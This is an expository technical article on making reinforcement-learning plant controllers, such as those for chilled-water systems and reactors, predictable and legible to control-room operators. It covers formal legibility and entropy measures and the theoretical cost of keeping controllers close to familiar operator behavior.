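# Training learned controllers to behave predictably and legibly for operators

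## What operators need to foresee and why learned controllers make it hard

A learned controller is an automatic controller that learned to choose its moves from data, or from trial and error in a simulator or plant, rather than following a rule an engineer designed. A move is a change to a valve, a piece of equipment or a set point (a target value, such as a water temperature) at one time step. Engineers have trained such controllers for chemical reactors, compressed-air systems and the cooling of large buildings. They have mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves, receives a score for them and gradually favors those that score well. A learned controller can save energy or raise yield, but it can also make moves that the control-room operators did not expect, and they still have to run the plant when the automation goes off.

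### The layers of plant control

Large plants rarely run under a single controller. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, divides the automatic part of the control system into layers. At the bottom are PID loops (proportional-integral-derivative, the standard feedback controller), each of which typically holds one flow, level or temperature near its set point by adjusting one valve. A supervisory layer above them changes those set points, in some plants by model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the plant to plan a sequence of moves, applies the first and then plans again. At the top, where a plant has one, a real-time optimizer calculates the most profitable operating targets, which become set points for the supervisory layer. Skogestad's rule of thumb makes each layer four to ten times slower than the one below it, so that the lower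 layer can get close to its set point before the set point changes again. A simple loop covers 98% of the distance in four time constants.

Skogestad notes that industrial plants usually have no optimizer and that people often make the decisions above the valve loops. *Supervisory control*, a set of teaching slides, puts the operator in the same layers as the optimizer and MPC. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, by Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), found reinforcement learning applied in several of these layers, from tuning PID loops to scheduling set points. The supervisory layer matters most for operators because a learned controller there changes the set points they would otherwise change by hand.

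### Supervising and taking over

According to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), automation leaves the operator two tasks: to check that the automatic system is working correctly, and to step in or call someone more experienced when it is not. Stepping in can be as simple as switching to manual, as the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) describes it, but knowing what to do next is harder. An operator running a process by hand keeps in mind predictions about it and decisions about future actions, rather than raw readings, and this picture takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing, but an operator who has to take over from a machine in a hurry does not have that time.

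She concluded that if operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria, and work at a rate, that they can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically". She argued for this rather than testing it, and did not estimate how much efficiency would be lost. She also doubted that anyone could check a fast computer's decisions one by one; the operator could only judge whether they looked acceptable. To judge that, the operator needs some expectation to compare them with.

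The best-known cases of operators failing to foresee what automation will do come from aviation. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, recall that highly automated flight decks often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. When ice on a wing makes lift uneven, an autopilot can compensate without any visible sign until it nears its limits, and the crew then takes over late and abruptly. Bainbridge had described the same problem in process plants, where automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it. Klein and colleagues also warn that making a machine more adaptable may make it less predictable, which applies directly to learning systems.

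### A chilled-water plant

A plant that chills water for a group of buildings is simple enough to understand as a whole but still has most of the difficulties. *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers* (Guo and Barooah, 2025) describes the usual layout. One loop of water carries heat out of the buildings. Chillers (large refrigeration machines) move that heat into a second loop, the condenser water, which carries it to cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates and the rest cools. Pumps drive both loops, and many plants add a tank that stores cold water for later. Evaporation alone can cool the water only to the wet-bulb temperature (*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022), so the weather limits how cold the towers can make it.

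An operator or a controller has to choose the temperatures of the chilled water and the condenser water, how many chillers to run, and when to fill or empty the tank. These choices interact. In one simulated plant, raising the chilled water temperature by one degree made the chiller about 3% more efficient, but the buildings then needed more water, and pump power rises with roughly the cube of the flow.

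In most plants, a rule-based program called the sequence of operations makes these choices. An operator who has watched it for years knows how it behaves, such as at what load the second chiller comes on and how the condenser water temperature changes with the weather. Some of this behavior is recorded in the historian, a plant database of measurements, set points and operator actions over time, or in a building's management system. These records can be used to train a learned controller, and they are also the closest thing most plants have to a written account of what their operators consider normal.

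### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

The rule that maps what the controller measures to the move it makes is its policy. Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, set out the loop by which training improves one:

1. The controller reads the state of the plant: temperatures, flows, which machines are on.
2. It makes a move.
3. One time step later it receives the new state and a single number, the reward.
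4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that moves with high rewards after them become more likely, and the loop starts again.

Training aims to maximize the sum of rewards over time, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards matter. Training usually takes place in a simulator, because experimenting on a real plant can push it outside its safe range. Guo and Barooah built their model for this reason. When they cut the condenser flow to a tenth of normal in a widely used chiller model, it predicted return water at 90 °C, which no real chiller would produce. A controller in training will reach such extreme conditions, so the finished policy's behavior may come partly from conditions that no operator has ever run.

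*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a controller that learned from data. The controller, related to the one that cools Google's data centers, ran chiller plants at two real sites. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and chose a combination of 12 set points and on/off commands. Neural networks, retrained daily on the plant's own records, predicted how much energy each candidate combination would use. The program sampled 100,000 permitted combinations, discarded those likely to break a limit, such as one on water temperature, and normally chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty. Occasionally it chose an exploratory combination instead, favoring those whose predicted outcomes were uncertain because they yield the most informative data.

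The reward in that system was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. It did not depend on the previous move or on what anyone in the building expected. Two combinations that used the same energy earned the same reward, even if the operators saw one every day and had never seen the other. If the controller predicted that the unfamiliar one would save slightly more energy, it chose that one. The limits ruled out dangerous combinations but did not favor familiar ones among the rest.

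A reward for yield has the same gap. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Robustness via Integrated Multiple-Model Adaptive Control* (Rastegarpour, Feyzmahdavian and Isaksson, 2024) trained a controller for a simulated chemical reactor on the value of the product less the cost of feed and energy, with a deduction whenever density, outflow or temperature left its permitted band. Conventional MPC at least penalizes abrupt moves. Skogestad gives a typical cost function, which sums $(y-y_s)^T Q (y-y_s) + \Delta u^T R\, \Delta u$ over the planned steps. The first term penalizes missing the set points $y_s$, and the second, which engineers call move suppression, penalizes the size of each move, $\Delta u$. Move suppression favors small moves over large ones, though not familiar moves over unfamiliar ones. Neither of the two rewards just described has such a term.

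Another difference is that MPC keeps a plan of future moves in memory, which a screen could show. Bloor and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning looks for the best mapping from states to moves, not for a fixed sequence. A policy therefore gives only the present move. To learn what it will do at four o'clock, one has to predict the plant's state at that time and then run the policy on the prediction.

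### How unfamiliar the moves turn out to be

Learned controllers do not always behave strangely, because sometimes the policy that minimizes energy or cost is one that operators already know. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, trained controllers on small simulated cooling problems for an office building in Brisbane, with rewards based only on energy or cost. When the task was to choose the condenser-water temperature and the number of chillers, training arrived at roughly the rule already used in practice, which is to keep the water about 4 K above wet-bulb and start the second chiller at a load of about 720 kW.

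The chilled-water temperature came out differently. There the policy lowered the set point as the load grew, from about 7.75 °C at light loads to about 5.6 °C at heavy ones, a pattern that the common outdoor-air reset rule does not follow. The saving over simply leaving the set point fixed was 0.18%. In other words, a reward made of energy alone will give up a habit that everyone in the control room knows for less than a fifth of a percent. (Zhao and colleagues caution that differences this small are no larger than the error in their models, so the true saving could be nil.)

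With a storage tank, the unfamiliar strategy saved more money. The learned controller filled the tank mainly around midday, when solar generation makes electricity cheap, and not at night. It cut the weekly cost by 7.8% compared with a plant without storage, while the better of two hand-written rules cut it by 6.3%. A second training run that differed only in its random seed produced a controller that cut it by 4.0%, so the same reward can evidently lead to rather different controllers. All these figures come from simulation, with a single test week for each problem, and no operators took part.

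Including a familiar controller in the reward may do little to make the learned controller behave familiarly. During training, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the cost of a reference controller from the cost of the learned one at every hour. In the chilled-water problem, the reference was the ordinary fixed set point. The subtraction made learning easier but did not encourage the learned controller to act like the reference, because the reference's cost depended only on weather and load, not on anything the learned controller did.

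A plant might combine the chilled-water and storage strategies. At one o'clock on a hot weekday, for example, its learned controller has lowered the chilled water to 5.6 °C and is filling the tank while the buildings draw heavily on the same chillers. Under the Brisbane tariff, electricity costs 0.08 Australian dollars per kilowatt-hour until four and 0.48 from then until nine in the evening, so this combination may well be the cheapest one available. But to an operator used to a tank that fills at night, the plant seems to be working harder than it needs to at the worst time of day. Every reading is within limits and there is no alarm, but the operator can't tell whether the filling will stop at two, at four, or when the tank is full, or whether the chilled water will warm up again afterward. If a pump trips at half past two and the operator switches to manual, they take over a half-full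 tank without knowing whether the plant will depend on it that evening.

### Direction, size, timing and goal

The operator's uncertainty in that example has several parts, and they do not rise and fall together.

The simplest thing for an operator to foresee is the direction of the controller's next move, such as whether the chilled-water set point will go up or down as the load climbs. An operator can be sure of the direction and still be wrong about the size, and could mistake a two-degree drop for a fault if half a degree seemed likely. Operators also need to foresee the timing. A controller that acts every hour has 24 chances a day to start a chiller or switch the tank from filling to emptying, while one that acts every five minutes has 288.

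Operators also need to understand the goal behind a controller's move. Filling the tank at midday could be a way to buy cheap power or to hold down the plant's highest hourly demand, for which the Brisbane tariff has a separate charge. The reward that Zhao and colleagues used included both costs, but the trained controller did little to reduce peak demand. Its weekly peak was 275 kW, compared with 279 kW with no storage and 209 kW under a tuned rule. An operator who thought the midday filling was meant to limit the peak would have been wrong about the hour that set the demand charge. Researchers in human-robot interaction call behavior predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible when an observer can tell the goal from it early on.

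Reducing one kind of surprise may not reduce the others. A penalty on large moves makes the size of a move easier to predict, but not its direction. An operator who knows that the controller is trained to use cheap power still doesn't know whether filling starts at eleven or at one. For monitoring, direction and size may be enough, since a move that is wrong in either stands out. Timing and goal seem to matter more for taking over, because the operator needs to know what the plant is in the middle of doing. This ranking is an inference from Bainbridge's account of what operators keep in their heads, not a measured result.

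### Foreseeing a move and having it explained

Another response to surprising behavior is to explain the controller without changing it or its actions. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for an industrial compressed-air system. Its method feeds hand-picked plant states to a trained policy to check whether the responses are plausible, measures how sensitive each response is to each input, and uses a technique called SHAP to assign each input a share of the result. Engineers can use these checks to catch a badly trained policy.

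MITRE's *Quenching thirst for human machine teaming guidance* lists observability, the ability to see what an automated partner is doing, separately from predictability. A message on the screen that the tank is filling because power is cheap explains the controller's current action. Whether it helps the operator predict the next action depends on how well they can apply that reason to later conditions. A simple way to distinguish the two properties is to cover the screen and ask an operator who knows the plant what the controller will do next. The operator can answer if the behavior is predictable without the display.

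Klein and colleagues also want machines to display their intentions and upcoming actions, which is compatible with making a controller that needs less explaining. The subject here is how training can change the controller's moves so that operators can anticipate them. A controller held to moves that people expect may have to give up some of the savings that justified training it, whereas explaining its moves doesn't require that sacrifice.

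## Formal definitions of predictable and legible behavior

The precise definitions of predictable and legible behavior come from robotics, where a person working beside a robot arm, much like a control-room operator, sees a machine start to move and has to work out what it is doing. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) treats predictability as an observer's inference from a known goal to the motion, and legibility as an inference from the motion to an unknown goal. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the distinction to handwriting. People write legibly with some effort, for a reader, and predictably when they fall back on habit, as in a diary.

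### Two inferences in opposite directions

Both definitions start from a cost $C[\xi]$, which is whatever the observer believes the machine is trying to keep low over a trajectory $\xi$ (its whole course of motion). For a robot hand this could be the length of the path. The observer expects the cheapest trajectory but would not be astonished by one that is slightly worse, so Dragan and Srinivasa let the probability fall off exponentially with cost:

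$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto \exp(-C[\xi])$$

Motion is predictable when it is probable given the known goal $G$, and the predictability score is simply $\exp(-C[\xi])$.

Legibility uses Bayes' rule to turn this around. After watching the motion up to time $t$, the observer gives each goal a probability

$$P(G \mid \xi_{0 \to t}) \propto P(\xi_{0 \to t} \mid G)\,P(G)$$

where $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. To calculate the first factor, one compares the cost of reaching $G$ by way of the motion seen so far with the cost of the cheapest route from the start. A partial trajectory is therefore evidence for every goal to which it would be an efficient beginning. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole motion:

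$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

The weight $f(t)$ shrinks to zero at the end, time $T$, so a trajectory scores well only if it gives away its goal early.

Planning researchers use a third term, explicability. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, trace it to work by Kulkarni and colleagues on keeping a machine's plan close to the plan that an observer expects. A plan $\xi$ is explicable if its distance $d(\xi, \xi^H)$ from the expected plan $\xi^H$ is small, where $d$ could, for example, count the steps at which the two differ. Explicability is close to predictability, which Dragan and Srinivasa also suggest measuring as a distance, but it puts more emphasis on the fact that $\xi^H$ comes from the observer's own model of the machine, which may be wrong. Terminology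 also varies, and in some planning research predictability means leaving few possible ways to complete the plan.

### A worked example with two goals

Suppose a plant controller is either raising throughput (goal A) or correcting product quality (goal B), and the operator considers these equally likely. Two of the controller's possible moves have the following probabilities.

| | Probability under A | Probability under B | Probability of A after the move |
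|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Move 2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

If the controller is pursuing A and the operator knows it, move 1 is twice as predictable as move 2. An operator who does not know the goal learns little from move 1, because it raises the probability of A only from 0.5 to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55. Move 2 raises it to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05) = 0.86. Move 2 is more legible because it would be so unusual under B. If later moves had the same probabilities, the operator would have to see move 1 about ten times in a row to be as sure as after a single move 2, which would take most of an hour with a controller that acts every five minutes.

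Legibility also depends on the order of moves. With three steps weighted 3, 2 and 1 in place of $f(t)$, a controller that makes move 2 first and then move 1 twice scores 0.87, while one that makes move 1 twice and then move 2 scores 0.62. The two sequences are equally probable under A, and both leave the operator 90% sure of the goal by the end.

Legibility is less useful to an operator who already has a good idea of the goal. If A is the goal nine days out of ten, its probability is 0.92 after move 1 and 0.98 after move 2, so there is little reason to choose move 2, the less expected move.

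A machine that maximizes legibility alone can behave very oddly. Suppose a move has probability 0.01 under goal A and 0.0001 under goal B. According to the formula, seeing it would make the operator 99% sure of A, although even someone who knew the goal was A would expect the move only one time in a hundred. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) prove that with two goals the optimization can push a trajectory arbitrarily far from what anyone expects. The formula compares only the goals on its list, whereas a real observer may decide that the machine is broken or doing something else. They therefore maximize legibility within a limit, $C[\xi] \le \beta$. In their tests with novices, legibility rose inside the limit, but outside it people became less confident of the robot's intent.

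### Legibility as a training objective

These scores judge a finished trajectory. To use them on a learned controller, one has to build them into the way it chooses each move. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after making move $a$ in state $s$, and choose the move with the highest value. Persiani and Hellström assume a machine with several trained policies and an observer who knows them all, starts with even odds and updates by Bayes' rule. They then adjust the Q-values of the policy in use, $\pi_R$:

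$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha \log P^H(\pi_R \mid s,a)$$

The added term is zero if the move would make the observer certain of the right policy, and more negative the less certain the observer would be. In the two-goal example it is −0.61 for move 1 and −0.15 for move 2, so with $\alpha = 1$ the controller chooses move 2 unless move 1 earns over about 0.45 more units of reward. The adjustment comes after ordinary training, so the learning algorithm doesn't need to change.

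This was tested on a simulated agent that moved through tunnels scattered with obstacles and patches of four colors. The agent earned reward on patches of its target color and had a separate policy for each possible target.

| $\alpha$ | Share of available reward | Runs without a collision | Observer's average probability for the true policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 95% | 0.36 |
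| 1 | 0.76 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 87% | 0.51 |

Persiani and Hellström conclude that only high values of $\alpha$ bring a noticeable loss. That is fair for the reward, but collisions rose from 1% of runs to 5% at the smallest value they tried, which is a noticeable loss in safety. The experiment involved no people, and the "observer" was a copy of the agent's own network, so the last column measures how well the network can identify the agent's policies. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) applies the same adjustment in a general architecture and still defines legible behavior as behavior that helps an observer tell the policy in use from the others under consideration.

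Another approach puts legibility into the reward during training. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Faria and colleagues in which each goal is a separate reward function, and the machine's reward is the probability that an observer would assign to the correct one. Liu, Pan and colleagues' own version subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between what other agents believe and the true goal. In their example, a leader knows which exit to use and a follower has to guess. The pair need 18 moves in total when the leader takes the shortest route, but 16 when it takes a longer route that makes the exit obvious. The observers here are programs, but the same calculation would apply to human observers. Legible behavior appears to reduce performance more if one measures only the machine's own efficiency and leaves out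 what the observer does with the information.

For a controller that produces one move at a time, a score for single moves is the easiest to use. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed one in *Legible Shared Autonomy* for a robot arm that assists people with motor impairments. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the move's probability under the intended goal to its probability under the most confusable alternative. It is 0.18 for move 1 above and 1.79 for move 2. The arm picks the action with the highest weighted sum of this score and progress toward the goal. In their user studies, people understood the arm better and had to steer it less.

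### Learned observers and adjustable legibility

All of these objectives need a model of the observer, which researchers have usually written by hand. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) proposed learning it instead. Its neural network scores every point of a trajectory for each candidate goal, adds up the scores and converts the totals into probabilities. Training fits these to target probabilities. The targets could be how often people guess each goal after watching the trajectory, but in the experiments they came from existing hand-written models. The network could imitate those models, even with new arrangements of goals, but the experiments don't show how well it would capture the guesses of real people.

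More recently, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) made the degree of legibility adjustable in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*. They used a diffusion policy, which refines random noise step by step into a trajectory like those in its training data, and added a setting that runs from −1 (ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (legible). They generated a wide range of curved paths, ranked them by how early and clearly each one pointed to its goal, and trained the policy on the ranks. In simulated reaching tasks, raising the setting made the paths steadily more legible by their score. It is less clear that a setting of 0 produces predictable paths, because 0 stands for the path of median legibility and the ranking doesn't test whether an observer would expect that path.

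*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that switches to a legible style when another possible goal lies near the robot's route and otherwise takes the efficient path. When a simulated arm reached for one of two blocks in an ambiguous scene, the policy scored 0.70 for keeping clear of the wrong block, compared with 0.52 for an ordinary diffusion policy, but only 0.43 for efficiency, compared with 0.67. In unambiguous scenes it scored higher than the ordinary policy for efficiency, 0.80 against 0.65. Sacrificing efficiency for legibility only when the goal is in doubt seems sensible for a plant as well, although operators would have to get used to two styles and know when the controller switches between them. Neither of these diffusion studies has tested its trajectories on people yet.

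### Penalizing entropy

A different line of work does without goals and tries to make the machine's behavior less uncertain in general. Its measure is entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss. The entropy rate $\bar h^{\pi}$ is the average amount of new uncertainty per time step in the sequence of states that a policy $\pi$ produces. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, call their method Predictability-Aware RL. It looks for the policy that maximizes

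$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - k\,\bar h^{\pi}$$

where $k$ sets how much reward to give up for a lower entropy rate.

The entropy rate is awkward to use in training, because the contribution of each state depends on the whole policy and not only on the move just made. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore replace it with a surrogate, the uncertainty about the next state $y$ once the current state $x$ and the action $u$ are known:

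$$s(x,u) = -\sum_y P(y \mid x,u)\,\log P(y \mid x,u)$$

Averaged over time, the surrogate is never larger than the true entropy rate, and the two are equal for a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Some deterministic policy provably minimizes the surrogate, and any such policy also minimizes the true entropy rate. In practice, a neural network learns to predict the next state, and the logarithm of its squared error is the entropy estimate.

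The resulting controllers avoid situations whose outcomes they can't predict. In one simulated task, a robot learned to go around a slippery part of the floor that gave it a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction at each step. In another, it gave up a little reward to switch off moving obstacles before crossing the room. On a simulated highway, compared with cars trained by PPO, a standard algorithm, cars trained with $k = 0.1$ stopped overtaking and drove more slowly on average (5.11 against 5.62). They collected more reward in total (21.1 against 18.9) because they stayed on the road longer, but roughly 5% less per time step.

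The method's effect on reward depends heavily on $k$. At $k = 0.05$, two simulated walking robots, Walker and Ant, received slightly more reward than under PPO, though the differences were far smaller than the spread between runs. At $k = 0.5$, their reward fell by about 60%, and that of a third robot, HalfCheetah, fell by 14%. The entropy rate fell for all three robots.

### Low entropy and human foresight

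Jarne Ornia and colleagues reason that a machine with minimal entropy would repeat the same trajectory, so anyone could predict it from past data. This works for a robot that crosses the same room every time, but a cooling plant never has exactly the same combination of weather, load and equipment twice, so its operators need to predict what the controller will do in new conditions.

Making a policy deterministic may not help operators anticipate it at all. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues built reads 50 measurements. Even if a policy registered only whether each one was high or low, it would distinguish more than a quadrillion situations, and it could assign each its own action without any randomness. Such a policy has zero entropy given the state, but no operator could anticipate it. Conversely, a controller that chooses between 6.0 °C and 6.1 °C with equal probability adds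 a full bit of entropy at every step, but this would hardly bother anyone.

The surrogate widens this gap because it takes the action as given. It measures how uncertain the plant's response is after the controller acts, but the operator is trying to predict the action itself. As Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out, the surrogate is zero for every policy in a deterministic environment, so penalizing it there would not favor any policy over another. Their experiments also include DDPG, whose policies are always deterministic. On two of the three robots in that comparison, DDPG had the highest entropy rate of all the methods. On Ant, for example, its rate was 4.14, compared with −0.70 for the predictability-aware version with $k = 1$. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities.) So a deterministic policy did not make a robot's motion easy to predict, even for a learned model.

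What matters to an operator is how surprising the controller's moves are given their own expectations. If $p_H(a \mid s)$ is the probability that an operator assigns to move $a$, the average surprise splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log p_H(a \mid s)] = H(\pi) + D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_H)$$

The first part is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from what the operator expects. Making a policy deterministic removes only the first part. Under goal A in the example above, a controller that always makes move 2 has zero entropy, but each move surprises the operator by 1.7 bits, compared with 0.7 bits if it always makes move 1. Reducing the second part requires information about what operators expect, which an entropy penalty doesn't provide.

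Another way to rule out intricate policies is to limit how much information they use. According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, *Robust predictable control* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) does this by penalizing each bit of information a policy draws on, which produces simpler behavior. (Two bits are enough to tell four equally likely situations apart.) When Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the method, Ant scored about 5,640 with a limit of five bits and 2,080 with two, while Hopper, another simulated robot, did about equally well with either. They present the comparison as qualitative. Limiting information helps with the problem of the quadrillion situations, since a policy that makes few distinctions gives an operator less to learn. But it doesn't ensure that those distinctions are ones the operator already uses. A controller that starts a second chiller whenever the return water passes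 11.3 °C uses very little information, yet it will surprise operators who don't know the threshold. None of these entropy and information results involved people.

### Goals and observers in a plant

In the robot studies, a goal is usually a place, and the motion ends on arrival. A plant runs indefinitely, so its controller needs goals it can keep pursuing, such as throughput or quality. Persiani and Hellström's definition allows for this because it compares policies and needs no end point. Faria and colleagues' idea of giving each goal a reward function allows for it too. But a learned controller often has a single reward that sums all its objectives, so in a sense it is always pursuing the same goal, and the operator wants to know which part of the reward explains the current move. An engineer would have to list the plausible answers and train or derive a policy for each.

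For the midday tank filling in the Brisbane simulations, the possible goals would be using cheap power and lowering the peak. Filling at full rate during the hour when the buildings draw most heavily on the chillers raises the peak, so it fits only the first goal and is highly legible by the formula. But a move is legible only to someone who already knows what the controller would do under each goal, and an operator used to night filling does not.

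The cost $C$ also needs care, because it has to describe what the operators think the controller is minimizing. If an engineer set it equal to the plant's energy cost, the policy with the lowest energy use would count as the most predictable, even where it abandons the familiar reset rule for almost no saving. The historian shows how often operators made each move under given conditions, which is a reasonable start on $p_H$, but it usually doesn't record why. Estimating legibility would therefore probably mean asking operators to guess the goal behind stretches of recorded operation, much as Wallkötter and colleagues propose for robots.

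A controller also has more than one operator, and they may expect different behavior from it. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they thought a two-armed robot would reach for a bottle, and each gave a different trajectory and a different reason. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would knock over the object next to the bottle, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. Operators who have shared a control room for years probably agree more than that, but a model fitted to the average of several shifts could still fail to match any individual operator. Operators also look at the controller only occasionally. The weight $f(t)$ favors early recognition, with time measured from the start of a motion, but in a plant it would have to be measured from when the controller changes its goal or when the operator next looks at the screen.

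## What staying close to familiar behavior must cost in theory

A learned controller that stays closer to its operators' habits will usually save less money. The difference depends mainly on how the benefit changes between the habitual action and the best one, and can be calculated for simple cases.

### Performance cost and the trade-off curve

*Plantwide control* (Skogestad, 2000) defines the loss of a control strategy as $L = J - J_{\text{opt}}$, where $J$ is the plant's actual operating cost and $J_{\text{opt}}$ is the lowest cost possible under the same conditions and constraints. Performance cost is the part of this loss that comes from making a controller more predictable or recognizable. Both costs must be compared under the same constraints, because a controller that lets the water temperature drift past its limit will appear to have a low operating cost.

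To see how performance cost varies, one chooses a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as a model of what operators have done in the past, and a measure $D$ of distance from it. The trade-off curve gives the highest expected benefit $r$ of any policy within each distance $\varepsilon$:

$$B(\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\,\{\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] : D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$, the curve gives the benefit of the habit. It can't fall as $\varepsilon$ grows, because a larger allowance only adds policies to choose from. It becomes flat once the best policy is within reach, and the performance lost at any smaller $\varepsilon$ is how far the curve lies below that flat level. The curve applies to a controller that is always running, so it doesn't include what a plant loses when operators switch off a controller they dislike.

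### Going part of the way to the optimum

Suppose operators habitually keep a set point at $u_h$ and the best value is $u^*$. If $u^*$ lies inside the permitted range, the cost curve is level there, and to a good approximation the loss nearby is quadratic:

$$L(u) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}k\,(u - u^*)^2$$

A controller that goes a fraction $f$ of the way from $u_h$ to $u^*$ still has $1-f$ of the distance left, so its loss is $(1-f)^2$ times the loss of the habit. The share of the possible gain that it keeps is therefore

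$$1 - (1-f)^2 = f(2-f)$$

Moving halfway from the habit to the optimum keeps 75% of the gain. Moving 30% of the way keeps about half, and the last 20% adds 4%. These shares don't depend on $k$ or on how far the habit is from the optimum, so a controller that moves the same fraction of the way in all conditions keeps the corresponding share of the year's total gain.

One way to get such a compromise is to add a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,(u-u_h)^2$ to the cost. The controller then moves a fraction $f = k/(k+\rho)$ of the way from the habitual set point to the optimal one. With several set points that don't interact, this fraction is larger where the cost is more sensitive to the set point. A set point with $k = 4\rho$ moves 80% of the way and keeps 96% of its gain, while one with $k = \rho/4$ moves 20% of the way and keeps 36%. In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna,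 Udluft and Runkler (2022) trained policies with an adjustable penalty on squared distance from recorded behavior and found that performance mostly varied smoothly with the setting.

The 25% of the possible saving that a halfway controller gives up may be very small in absolute terms. In the Brisbane chilled-water problem, the full saving over a fixed set point was 0.18% of the energy, so if the loss there is quadratic, stopping halfway would give up less than 0.05%.

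### Optima at a limit and separate good regions

The quadratic result holds only if the cost curve is flat at the optimum. If the benefit rises at a constant rate until it reaches a limit, a controller that goes a fraction $f$ of the way keeps only $f$ of the gain, so going halfway keeps 50%.

Skogestad's example of a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, shows how this can happen. When the top product is more valuable than the bottom product and energy is cheap, the most profitable policy is to boil as fast as the column can without flooding and to make the top product only just pure enough. If operators usually stay 6% below the maximum vapor flow, a controller that stays 3% below it recovers only about half of the profit they lose by running below that maximum. But when the bottom product is worth more and energy is expensive, the optimum can lie inside both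 limits, and the column then behaves more like the quadratic case. A change in prices can therefore change how much profit is lost by staying close to the operators' habits.

In intermediate cases, a limit cuts off a quadratic benefit before its peak. If the limit is halfway from the habit to the peak, going halfway to the limit keeps 58% of the available gain. More generally, if the benefit curve never bends upward between the habit and the optimum, going a fraction $f$ of the distance keeps at least $f$ of the gain.

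That guarantee no longer holds when there are two separate good regions. For example, the cost $J(u) = (u^2-1)^2 + 0.05(1-u)$ has its optimum very close to $u=1$. If the operators' habit is $u=-1$, the cost is 0.10 at the habit and almost zero at the optimum, but 1.05 halfway between them, more than ten times the cost at the habit.

Something similar could happen with a storage tank. If operators start filling it at midnight and the cheapest time is noon, a controller that averages the two hours will start at six in the evening. No operator would expect that, and power at that hour costs six times as much as at noon under the Brisbane tariff.

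Whether a controller can compromise between familiar and better behavior depends on the variable. *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) treats the number of running chillers as a whole-number choice, so there is no halfway point between running one and running two. The usual rule it describes adds a chiller when the load exceeds a certain share of running capacity and removes one when the load falls below a lower share, with a gap between the two thresholds to prevent frequent switching. A controller can compromise by moving these thresholds part of the way from their familiar values to better ones.

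### Which case plants resemble

In chemical plants, the most economical operating point of a typical process unit often lies where several constraints meet, according to Qin and Badgwell (2003) in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*. They also recount an early argument for model predictive control, that the real economic benefit comes from moving set points closer to a constraint without violating it. Skogestad, in *Work on self-optimizing control*, notes that keeping any margin from a constraint that is active at the optimum causes a loss.

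Compromising with operators who like to keep a margin is therefore relatively expensive in these plants. It may also be less necessary, since a controller that holds the vapor flow at its maximum is easy to predict. The controller becomes harder to predict when conditions change and a different constraint becomes the one that matters, which Skogestad says happens in many cases.

Cooling plants are closer to the quadratic case, at least for their water temperatures. Ahn and Mitchell (1999) fitted a quadratic function of the controlled and uncontrolled variables to the total power of a simulated chilled-water plant, and used that function to find the best temperatures. Zhao and colleagues also point to evidence that simple control laws come close to the optimum in chilled-water systems without storage.

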